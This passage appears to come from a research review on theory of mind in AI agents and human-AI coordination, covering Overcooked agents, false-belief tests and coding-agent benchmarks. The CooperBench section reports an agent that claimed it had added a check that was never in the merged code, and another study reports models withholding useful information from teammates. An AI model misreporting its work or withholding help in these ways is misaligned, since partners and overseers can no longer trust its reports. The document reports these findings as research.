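They compared this with a single agent trained to work with all ten partners. The tests used seven *Overcooked* kitchens, and all the partners were simulated. The selecting agent did as well or better in six kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. Its lead grew as the researchers added training partners. Choosing a specialist without the predictions gave worse results, so the inference helped. However, the agent did nearly as well when the networks predicted individual movements and button presses instead of intentions.

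Neither design prepares an agent for a partner who is adapting to it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) does so by building the levels of an interactive POMDP into the training. Level-0 agents each stick to one of three salad recipes. Level-1 agents train with them and learn to work with whichever recipe they meet. The level-2 agent trains with level-1 agents, so it meets partners who respond to what it does. It uses a network with memory to summarise the interaction so far and never calculates nested beliefs.

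The level-1 agents learned to wait and see what their partner was making, and the level-2 agent learned to choose a recipe first in about four-fifths of games. When partners could make only some of the recipes, the level-2 agent sometimes picked up an ingredient and held it to see how they reacted. Partners who could use it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't.

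Biswas and colleagues also gave five existing designs the same training. The table shows how often each succeeded with new partners that adapt.

| Design | How it tracks the partner | Usual training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Memory of earlier games, no explicit partner model | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Learns to predict the partner's observations and actions | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | A variant of LIAM | 35% | 92% |
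| LILI | Summarises the partner's behaviour in earlier games | 44% | 68% |
| PACE | Learns to identify which partner it has | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL | Summarises the interaction so far | 63% | 82% |

Each design faced partners of the same design, so comparisons between rows are rough. Within each row the partners were the same, and every design did better after nested training, although the improvement was statistically clear for only four of the six. The Generalist gained 34 points without an explicit partner model, which suggests that practising with adaptive partners matters more than having a component to model them.

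Twenty-five people also played with NestRL and PACE. They completed the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, and their success rate rose over the games in a round only with NestRL. The study didn't test the Generalist with people, so it can't show how much of NestRL's success with them came from its design.

### Can a robust policy do without a partner model?

In the soup-and-salad kitchen, the robot doesn't need to reason about the cook's goals. It could follow a rule of chopping onions if she goes left and washing lettuce if she goes right. This earns 0.5 on average, as much as using Bayes' rule and more than the 0.2 from always wiping. An agent that practised with enough cooks could learn to do this without representing what any of them wanted. According to the rival view, good coordination comes from robust policies of this kind, where a policy is a way of choosing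 actions based on what the agent has observed.

The rule fails if the pot moves to the right-hand cupboard and the cook knows it. Walking left now suggests salad, but the robot still chops onions. Inverse planning infers the correct dish because it recalculates the likelihoods for the new kitchen. A defender of robust policies can reply that the agent should have been trained in more kitchens.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents only with copies of themselves, but across a range of up to 10¹⁷ generated kitchens, much as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. When paired with people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen, and people rated them the best to work with of the agents tested. In a simpler game where two agents had to go to different squares,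 an agent trained on many layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout it had never seen, compared with about 0.955 for perfect play. So practising in varied environments can replace both a model of people and a varied set of partners, at least in these games.

There is also evidence that training an agent with varied partners helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent called CoMeDi, trained with partners that follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

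But these successes may come from the design of *Overcooked* rather than from understanding partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents in the original game fail with new partners mostly because they face situations they never met in training. More varied training fixes that without the agent needing to understand its partner. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues therefore built a new version of the game that involves chance and gives players different information. In that version, practising in every situation was not enough to coordinate well, and some tasks required partners to develop a way of signalling while they played.

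Training with varied partners also helps only if they differ in the ways that matter. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent that had practised with partners of varying skill, all aiming for the highest score, added onions anyway, producing mixed soups that nobody had ordered.

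An agent may not have to choose between a robust policy and a partner model, because it can develop a partner model without a component designed for it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks with memory to play *Overcooked* with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others, and rewarded them only for serving soup. The agent could decide which job its partner did, so knowing the partner's strengths was useful.

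The researchers then tried to read the partner's speeds from the network's memory with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal numbers. At the start of a game the probe did no better than chance, but it improved as the agent saw more of its partner. Agents that trained with equally varied partners but couldn't assign jobs had much less of this information in memory, so the agent needed both varied partners and the ability to act on what it learned about them.

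This supports the rival view's claim that agents don't need a dedicated module, but not the stronger claim that they can do without information about their partners. If two partners look alike now but call for different responses, an agent that reacts only to the present scene must treat them the same. To respond differently to each, it has to remember something about their earlier behavior, and a record of what a partner wants or can do is a partner model in the sense used here.

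To find out whether a dedicated module for modeling partners helps, researchers would need to train agents with and without one on the same partners and then test them with the same people. A probe can show that a network contains information about its partner, but changing that information directly would test whether the network uses it. If altering the network's memory so that it represents a fast chopper as a slow one makes the agent assign that partner a different job, the information is guiding its choices. Replacing the partner in the middle of a game, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did, tests whether the agent updates its information.

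Researchers could use the moved pot to test whether an agent infers a partner's beliefs or has only learned a reaction. Two cooks have behaved identically so far and are now in identical kitchens, but only one was in the room when the robot moved the pot. A learned reaction becomes a poor explanation if the agent warns only the cook who was out, and still warns the right cook when one misses the move for a reason that never came up in training, such as looking the other way.

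## When a machine counts as having a theory of mind

Suppose the developer asks a language model what her coding agent thinks the pricing function returns, and the model correctly answers "pounds". She might conclude that the model has a theory of mind. That could mean any of three things:

- The system answers questions about minds correctly, which researchers call literal theory of mind.
- The system uses a correct partner model to choose its own actions, which they call functional theory of mind.
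- The system's internal workings contain a representation of what its partner believes or wants, separate from its record of what is true.

A system can answer questions about a partner's beliefs without acting on the answers. The same model might see the developer's edit, carry on with its own work and never warn the agent. A system can also act on a correct partner model without representing a mind internally. Suppose the shop's editor records which version of each file everyone last opened, and a short script messages anyone whose version is out of date. The script would have prevented the voucher bug, but its partner model is a list kept by other software. A network might also track its partner's beliefs in numbers that a probe can read, even though those numbers don't affect anything it writes or does.

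A machine can also adapt to its partners without being able to answer questions about them. The agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained to play *Overcooked* gave jobs to the partners who were good at them, but had no way of answering questions.

### False-belief stories

The debate about theory of mind in language models began with their answers to test questions. Michal Kosinski gave models 40 tests modeled on the Sally-Anne task, and in the results he published in 2024, the best model solved 75% of them. Tomer Ullman had responded to an early version of this work in 2023 by showing that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. One such change is to make the containers transparent. If Anne's box is glass, Sally can see the marble in it when she comes back and will look there. A model that still answers "the basket" has followed the usual plot without working out what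 Sally can see.

In *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun say it is reasonable to assume that people would have no trouble with such alterations. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared 1,907 people with language models on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker gives offence without knowing it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 had made the right inference about the speaker but tended not to commit to it. A model can therefore fail a test despite making the correct inference, or pass one because the plot is familiar.

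Gurney and colleagues raise the separate problem that the question "Where will Sally look?" is itself a prompt, because it identifies whose mind the child or the model should think about. They call theory of mind that depends on such cues "prompted" and theory of mind that starts without one "spontaneous". Researchers who study infants have tried to avoid prompts by measuring how long babies look at a scene. In one experiment, 15-month-olds' gaze suggested that they had followed an actor's false belief, although results of this kind have not replicated well. Prompts are rare at work. Just before the developer edited the pricing file, for example, nobody asked her what the agent believed.

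### From answering to acting

Matthew Riemer and colleagues introduced the terms "literal" and "functional" in a 2025 paper arguing that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. We expect a person who can predict what a partner will do to use that prediction when choosing their own move. Riemer and colleagues argued that we can't assume the same of a language model, because it may reason differently from one question to the next. They found that many open models could predict a simple partner's behaviour well but struggled to adapt to it.

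*SimpleToM*, by Yuling Gu and colleagues, shows a similar gap within a single story. For example, Mary picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. Models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, and whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. They usually answered the first question correctly but often got the second wrong, even though Mary has no reason to report mould she doesn't know about.

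*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison in a simulated house. Teams of agents, usually two or three, have to put objects in the right places and open or close the right cupboards. Each agent is barred from some rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. A team succeeds if everything is in the right state at the end. The researchers then ask each agent what another agent knows. This table shows the percentage of single attempts in which seven models succeeded, on a standard and a hard set of tasks.

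| | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

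Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard tasks, the models averaged 45.0% on the questions but no model completed any task in all three attempts. This compares a lenient measure of answering with a strict measure of acting. When both are measured on single attempts, the gap on the hard tasks is still wide, with averages of 45.0% for answering and 5.2% for acting. But on the standard tasks there is no gap on average, and five of the seven models acted at least as well as they answered.

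The way the researchers made the tasks may explain part of this difference. An AI agent wrote them from examples that were mostly tasks other models had failed (80% for the standard set and 90% for the hard one). Selecting for failed tasks lowers the acting scores by design, but it needn't lower the answering scores, which more than doubled from the standard set to the hard one. The hard tasks therefore show that a team can fail even when its members know a good deal about one another, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

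Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to agents mishandling who knew what. In one, a picture frame had to go on a particular kitchen cabinet, and only one agent knew which. That agent spent the first 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, a second agent guessed the cabinet and told a third to put the frame there. By the time the correction came, the third agent had no messages left and the attempt was nearly over. The first agent knew the right cabinet but didn't account for the others not knowing it. The researchers had checked that agents could complete each task when every agent had all the private information, so the tasks were physically possible. They acknowledge that for weaker models, more work is needed to distinguish difficulty acting in the house from poor coordination.

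An agent that withholds a useful fact might still understand its partner well. In the experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents neither lost nor gained anything by sharing information, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Several widely used models withheld information anyway, although they understood the task and did nearly as well as possible when the researchers automated the sharing. Paying the sender a small bonus helped these models, while other models needed an explicit procedure to follow. Silence in the simulated house could similarly occur because an agent understands its partner poorly or because it has only a weak tendency to help, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

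### Two coding agents against one

A fairer test of coordination compares a team with a single agent doing the same work. Khatua and colleagues did this in CooperBench. Each of the 652 tasks has two features, and they assigned either both features to one agent or one feature to each of two agents.

| Tasks solved, of 652 | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
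| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Every model did worse in a pair than alone. The difficulty that splitting work always adds is unlikely to be the only cause. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while pairs of agents solved about three. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs using the best models failed about half the time.

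The researchers attributed 42% of the failures they read by hand to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In a typical broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain it. The partner couldn't have found out, because each agent worked in its own copy of the code. In one communication failure, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got a reply. Only the wrong expectations are clearly failures to model a partner. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to them, since it teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify, and agents working in separate copies have to rely on such claims.

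Letting agents send messages made almost no difference to their success. GPT-5 solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages. Messages did reduce clashing edits, especially when an agent began by announcing a plan. Clashes occurred in 29.4% of the runs that began with a plan, compared with 51.5% of the others.

These success rates are now out of date. *Relic* describes a system for organising teams of agents that solved 79.1% of the 469 CooperBench tasks its developers considered usable, and reports 59.1% for the strongest earlier system without a lead agent. The developers also compared different set-ups on 47 of the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. One agent working alone solved 26, two agents in CooperBench's original set-up solved 13, and two agents in the new system solved 28. So even with the newer model, a pair in the original set-up solved half as many tasks as a single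 agent, and changing the software around the model was enough to make up the difference. The sample is small, and the developers were testing their own system. Better software can also help without improving anyone's model of their partner. In the shop example, the style guide's "all amounts in pence" would have done this.

Newer models also seem to lose less performance as teams grow. In an early trial on 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, found a much smaller drop, from 48.8% to 43.1% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were fairly stable in larger teams, while weaker open models did markedly worse. The tasks differ too much to compare the two drops directly.

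### Reading an opponent

Partners in a shared project can succeed without thinking about each other if their parts happen to fit. Succeeding this way is harder against an opponent who adapts. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer programs.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a program plays the employer, who chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by anticipating the inspections. The program tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for how the employee would react to the program's past choices. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not significantly different. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 and a DeepSeek model 0.359, because both shirked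 in at least 95% of rounds.

The researchers then told these two models and Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three earned much more, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.556. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so the gains don't show that the models already understood the employer and only needed a prompt to use that understanding. Making predictions also led them to vary their choices, which helps against an opponent that exploits predictable players. The groups that switched more often earned more, so a model can act better without understanding its opponent better.

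The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest didn't reason about the player's beliefs, and the other two reasoned one and two levels deep. In this game, GPT-5 outperformed people against every program. It also did better against the more sophisticated programs, while people did slightly worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices to estimate what each player believed about the opponent. By this estimate, GPT-5 adapted to all three programs, but people reliably adapted only to the simplest.

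The conditions favoured GPT-5. It saw a list of the last ten rounds before each choice and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and had to rely on memory. The researchers acknowledge that giving people and GPT-5 the same history would have made the comparison stronger. The estimated beliefs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the same choices they are meant to explain. Players who more often adapted to the right level didn't reliably score higher either. GPT-5 played like someone who reads opponents well, but it might have done so by spotting regularities in the programs' moves.

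### Does matching patterns count?

That possibility is the basis of a general argument against crediting language models with a theory of mind:

1. A system has a theory of mind only if it predicts behaviour by attributing mental states.
2. A system that matches a new situation to similar ones it has met before can predict behaviour without attributing any mental states.
3. Language models make their correct predictions by matching in this way. They have read countless stories about false beliefs, and they fail when somebody alters a familiar story slightly.
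4. Language models therefore don't have a theory of mind, however often they are right.

The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of its causes and effects. On this view, a system attributes a belief to Sally if it is in a state that depends on what she has seen and guides what it predicts, says and does about her.

A functionalist can accept the first premise and question the second, because it matters which pattern the system matches. Suppose a model has learned that when a character leaves and an object moves, the answer is the first container. It gets the glass box case wrong, and it isn't attributing anything to Sally. But if the pattern is that people act on what they last saw, and the model applies it correctly to glass boxes, moved pots and out-of-date files, then applying the pattern is attributing beliefs. A child who understands what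 Sally believes may be doing much the same thing.

The third premise is about particular models, so researchers have to retest it for each new one. Ullman's alterations are good evidence about a model from 2022 or 2023 but weak evidence about one released this year. A model's errors also don't prove that it lacks understanding when it succeeds. The people who judged De Freitas and colleagues' cartoons credited the guards with knowledge they couldn't have, but we wouldn't conclude that those people lack a theory of mind.

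People's results on theory of mind tests can have simpler explanations too. Gurney and colleagues describe a task in which people respond faster when a figure in a picture can see the same dots they can. An arrow in the figure's place has the same effect, so the faster responses may not show that people track what the figure sees. Gurney and colleagues doubt that any widely accepted test, for children or adults, is free of such problems. A critic who rejects every result that might have a simpler explanation would have to reject most of the evidence about people as well.

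A stronger example for the critic is an imaginary machine that stores a reply to every question anyone could ask it. It would pass any question-and-answer test, yet almost everyone agrees that it would understand nothing. Functionalists can agree, because their view concerns a system's internal organisation as well as its output. The machine has a separate entry for each question, so no single state in it functions as a belief about Sally. But if functionalists agree, they must accept that correct behaviour alone can't prove that a system has a theory of mind. Correct behaviour can only make stored replies an implausible explanation, as it does when the situations are too new and varied for anyone to have prepared for them.

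Looking inside the system would be a more direct test. Sohail and colleagues cite work on open models that found internal activity corresponding to another person's perspective, and other work that traced social reasoning to a very small share of a model's parameters. Outside researchers can't examine GPT-5 this way, so its success at rock-paper-scissors is evidence about how it acts but doesn't establish what it represents internally.

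The pattern-matching argument therefore shows that false-belief scores can't establish a theory of mind by themselves, but not that a language model could never have one. Researchers can look for a single state that a model uses for several tasks. If somebody tells a model that the coding agent has just reopened the pricing file, the model should change its answer about what the agent believes, its prediction of the code the agent will write, and its decision whether to send a warning. In the story about the mouldy crisps, models often got Mary's belief right and her behaviour wrong, as they would if they had worked out the two answers separately.

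## What happens when people and AI systems model each other

A coding agent and the developer it works for each build up a picture of the other. Each may also act on a guess about how the other sees them. Mutual modelling between a person and an AI system therefore has four parts, and a mistake in just one can spoil the work.

| Part | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model of the agent | She thinks it remembers yesterday's session, when she told it that large refunds need a manager's approval. | She doesn't repeat the rule, and its code approves every refund. |
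| The agent's model of the developer | She asks whether refunds could be in pence, and it takes the question as a request. | It rewrites a file she wanted to leave alone. |
| Her estimate of its model of her | It knows she is experienced and warns her about rounding only because this case is unusual. She thinks it takes her for a beginner. | She treats the warning as routine and ignores it. |
| Its estimate of her model of it | She knows it can run the payment tests and leaves them to it. It expects her to think that it can't. | It waits for her to run the tests, so nobody does. |

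Giving the agent better information about what the developer wants would prevent only the second of these mistakes.

The four parts come from a framework in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024). In it, each side interprets the other's mind and can also interpret how the other interprets its own. Wang and Goel describe communication as a loop with three stages: the AI interprets the user, the user sees from its reply how it has interpreted them, and the user's reaction lets the AI revise its interpretation. Goel's agent SAMI went through all three stages when a student corrected its record of where she lived.

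The loop can also keep a mistake going. Wang and Goel note that people give simpler commands to a chatbot they think can't follow complicated ones, and that a chatbot gives simpler answers when a user's needs look simple. A user who underestimates the chatbot may therefore get simple answers that seem to confirm her low opinion of it, and the mistake goes unnoticed until she tries something harder.

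Two studies that Wang and Goel summarise concern the last two parts. In the first, an AI teaching assistant answered questions in an online class of about 376 students for ten weeks, and every two weeks the students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable it seemed. Ratings tended to be lower when questions were wordier, and higher when questions were easier to read or more positive in tone. A system might therefore be able to estimate how people see it from how they write to it. But the researchers predicted the perceptions of the class as a whole, which is easier than predicting one student's.

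In the second study, researchers interviewed 20 students and surveyed 198, showing them personality descriptions that an AI had supposedly inferred. The researchers had made up the descriptions, and some were deliberately wrong. Some students who received a wrong description found truth in it, and others blamed themselves for the error or forgave the AI. This is a problem for the third stage of the loop, because an AI can't revise a mistaken picture of someone if that person accepts it.

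### Burgers for two

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a team does better when the AI has a model of the person. A participant and an agent shared a ring-shaped kitchen based on *Overcooked* and made burgers to order under time pressure. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model now long out of date.

One version of the agent had a module in which the language model reviewed the 500-step game every 75 steps and wrote a description of the person's habits and plans, which guided the agent's actions. The other version lacked this module. Each of the 68 participants played three games with each version, knowing only that there were two kinds of agent. The researchers also split participants into four groups by who could send messages. The table shows the average of each participant's best score.

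| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. The largest gap between the two versions was about 7 points, and the lowest-scoring burger was worth 15. Yet participants agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with the version that had the module. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but statistically significant.

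Most participants said they felt understood when the agent complemented what they were doing instead of repeating it. For example, an agent that starts cooking the beef while its partner chops lettuce gives that impression, whether or not the team serves more burgers.

The scores are harder to explain. Both players could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was carrying, and either could make a burger alone, so modeling the partner could add little useful information. Participants could also adapt to whichever agent they had, which may have made up for the simpler agent's lack of the module. Zhang and colleagues had earlier paired both versions with a rule-based partner that couldn't adapt, and the version with the module averaged 136 points, compared with 115.5 for the version without it. That fits the second explanation, but each version played only ten games, and the scores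 varied so much that a gap this large would occur more than one time in ten even if the module did nothing. The module may also not have been very good, or the experiment, with 68 participants, could have missed a small benefit.

Being able to send messages didn't help either, as teams scored highest when neither the person nor the agent could send them and lowest when both could. Participants steered with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to send a message, and most of those who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. They found it hard to read the agent's messages while playing, and watched what it did instead. Clark and Brennan's account of grounding predicts this. It holds that people choose whatever takes the least joint effort, and in a kitchen where everything is visible, acting often takes less effort than sending a message.

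Later experiments suggest that the partner's design can matter more than it did here, and that a skilled agent can still make a team perform worse. The agent that Biswas and colleagues trained with adaptive partners completed far more dishes with people than a rival design did. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) added automated co-workers to teams playing a video game in a laboratory. Team performance fell, even though the AI was better at the task than people were. Part of the reason may be that the human partners changed how they played.

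### Who works well with an AI

Zhang and colleagues varied the AI's model of the person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied the person's model of the AI, using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from a language model.

Raw scores from such a test mix up how good people are at the problems, how well they work with the AI, and how hard their problems were. Item response theory, which exam designers use, separates people's abilities from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the probability that someone solves a problem is

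*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Riedl and Weidmann's version estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Suppose two people each have a solo ability of 0 and face a problem of difficulty 1. Each has a 27% chance of solving it alone. If their abilities with AI are 1.5 and 0.5, their chances with AI are 62% and 38%, a difference that a test of solo work would not show.

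Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities are distinct. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. People who were good at the problems still did best overall, but less skilled people gained the most. The gains are measured against people working without help, so they don't show what the person added to what the model could have done alone.

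People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but no better on their own. This skill might help because the model receives only what the user types, so a user who keeps track of what it hasn't been given will supply the missing facts. Markiewicz and colleagues found a similar link between theory of mind and communication in pairs of people.

But the study didn't randomly assign perspective-taking skill, so it can't show that this skill caused people's success. The skill wasn't linked to success when people worked alone, which counts against some other explanations, such as general intelligence or effort. Skills that matter only in conversation could still explain the result. For example, people who write clearly or have spent more time with chatbots may seem better at taking perspectives and also get better answers.

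Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with moment-to-moment changes in a user's perspective-taking. Fixed traits such as education can't explain those changes, but interest in the problem might. A user who becomes more interested may start considering what information the AI has and also write more carefully, which could itself improve the replies. An experiment could separate these causes by telling a randomly chosen half of the users exactly what information the AI does and doesn't have. If those users got better results than the rest, the likely reason would be their better understanding of the AI.

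### Predicting a partner without helping it

A person can model an AI partner accurately and still have no reason to cooperate, as in the game where two developers decide whether to write notes for each other. The person can even learn from an accurate model that exploiting the partner is safe.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games of this kind with either a person or an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI to cooperate and had no trouble predicting its behavior, but they cooperated less with it than with people because they cared less about letting it down.

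That attitude isn't universal. Deroy and her colleagues later ran two such games in the United States and Japan. American participants cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. The Japanese participants also felt much the same about exploiting a cooperative machine as exploiting a cooperative person.

Whether people cooperate with an AI agent also depends on how the agent behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested agents that could talk to people before a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the 1,152 participants met an agent designed to be helpful, some a selfish one, and some a fair one that weighed both sides' interests but slightly favoured its own. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as people do. The helpful agents may have got less because people felt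 free to take advantage of an agent that asked for nothing.

In other experiments the penalty is small or absent. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) describes groups of three people and a bot, with the bot introduced as either a person or an AI. Among 236 participants, cooperation did not differ significantly between the two labels and depended mostly on how the group behaved. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people chat with GPT-5.2 and play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with it. Cooperation was high, and at first it was about as common as it had been between people in an earlier experiment. Repetition may help explain this, since letting a partner down can hurt a player in later rounds.

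People can also change their behaviour when the AI only gives advice. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied how people who could not use AI themselves played two games in groups of four. Some knew that nobody in their group could use AI, and others knew that some members might.

In the first, each player had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 to everyone in the group, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost its owner 0.6. A player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

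The second game was a coordination problem. Each player divided 20 hours between a private project, which paid 1 per hour, and a shared one, which paid each player 1.6 times the lowest number of hours anyone put in. If all four put 20 hours into the shared project, each earns 32. If all four put in none, each earns 20. But a player who puts in 20 hours while someone else puts in none earns nothing. If each of the other three will put in either 20 hours or none, a player who puts in 20 earns 32*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the other three all put in 20. This beats the guaranteed 20 from the private project when *p* is above 0.625. If the other three decide independently, the player has to be about 86% sure that each of them will put in 20.

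Atella-Suri and Kube expected the possibility of AI advice to lower contributions in the first game and raise effort in the second. They reasoned that people would expect AI advice to be selfish but also to be good at spotting that everyone gains from high effort. In fact both fell:

| | Nobody can use AI | Others may use AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 | 22% |
| Hours of effort | 12.62 | 10.40 | 18% |

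(The paper gives drops of 29% and 21%, but those are percentages of the lower figures.)

Participants responded to others in largely the same way in both conditions. When they were asked what they would do for each amount the others might contribute, similar shares said they would be more generous if others were. But in the second game, participants who knew that other group members might use AI expected less effort from them, thought less effort was appropriate, and felt more distant from them.

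Everyone in that condition had been told the truth about the group, and they coordinated worse as a result. Their pessimism was not necessarily mistaken. If each player expects the others to hold back because of the AI, it makes sense for all of them to hold back, much as neither general attacks when each doubts the other. Telling everyone who may use AI can therefore do harm unless something else, such as a shared record of past effort, gives people a reason to stay confident.

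Disclosure also mattered in an earlier experiment with 3,552 participants. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) reports less trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination when an AI made the partner's decision. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, this happened only when participants knew the AI was deciding, not when they were unsure. Hiding the AI would avoid the drop but leave people with inaccurate models of their partners.

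### Adaptation with or without theory of mind

In *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue that good collaboration requires the person and the AI system to adapt to each other, but doesn't require the AI to have a theory of mind. They want researchers to study how people and AI change each other's behaviour while working together, instead of giving AI systems psychological tests in isolation.

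Yin and colleagues' main evidence is the burger experiment, where the agent's theory of mind didn't improve scores. They say people's better understanding of the agent mattered instead. But scores didn't improve with that understanding either, so the experiment supports its importance no more than it supports the importance of the agent's theory of mind. The experiment also didn't compare an agent that adapts with one that doesn't. Both versions of the agent used the recent history of the game, including the person's actions, when revising their plans. The theory of mind module only added a written description of the person.

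Much of the disagreement depends on what "theory of mind" means. Yin and colleagues reserve genuine theory of mind for minds with bodily experience, but accept that an AI that tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour might have one in a narrow technical sense. Nothing in the shop or the kitchen seems to require bodily experience. Theory of mind in the narrow sense is harder to do without, because adapting to partners who look alike but want different things requires a model of the partner.

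Adapting without such a model can also fail because both sides adapt. For example, if the developer and the agent both try to fix the voucher bug, the units end up mismatched again. Each needs to estimate how the other will respond.

Yin and colleagues' claims are better supported when they concern the person's side of the partnership, which many experiments barely allow for. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined earlier studies and found that few gave people feedback on how they were doing. Those that did tended to find a benefit from combining people with AI. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not fully explain the benefit. A direct test would give feedback to only some participants, and pair half of each group with an agent that updates its record of the person and half with one whose record is frozen. Each partner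 would also need information that the other lacks, which was not the case in the burger kitchen task.

### Attributing too much mind

People readily describe AI systems as knowing, wanting and understanding things, even when they are sure that the systems have no inner life. To explain this, Macrine (2026) hypothesizes that the brain takes fluent conversation as a sign of a living, vulnerable creature, because throughout human evolution only such creatures could talk fluently and respond to what someone had just said. Language models are the first things to do this without being alive. If this is right, people's impression that there is someone there should depend on how a system talks, regardless of what they believe about it. The paper reports no experiment, so this prediction still needs testing.

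The evidence is mixed. In the study of false personality descriptions, people's knowledge of AI affected how much their trust changed, though trusting a system is different from sensing a mind in it. Deroy's participants expected machines to cooperate but were more willing to exploit them, so people can believe a machine has good intentions without feeling they owe it anything. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment in which people shifted towards the fully rational choice when playing against language models. Some said they expected the models to reason well and to cooperate.

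When a developer says the agent thinks the function returns pounds, she attributes a belief to it and correctly predicts the voucher bug. She would be wrong to also assume that, like a colleague, it would have mentioned any change it noticed or would remember being corrected yesterday. Attributing a mental state does harm when it leads to predictions like these, which are true of people but false of the agent. Feeling understood can add to the harm. Participants in the burger kitchen felt better understood but scored no higher, and a developer with the same feeling may stop checking the agent's work.

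She could also attribute too little to the agent. If she thinks of it as a kind of autocomplete, she may not realize it has inferred from her earlier messages that she cares more about speed than accuracy, so she won't correct the inference.

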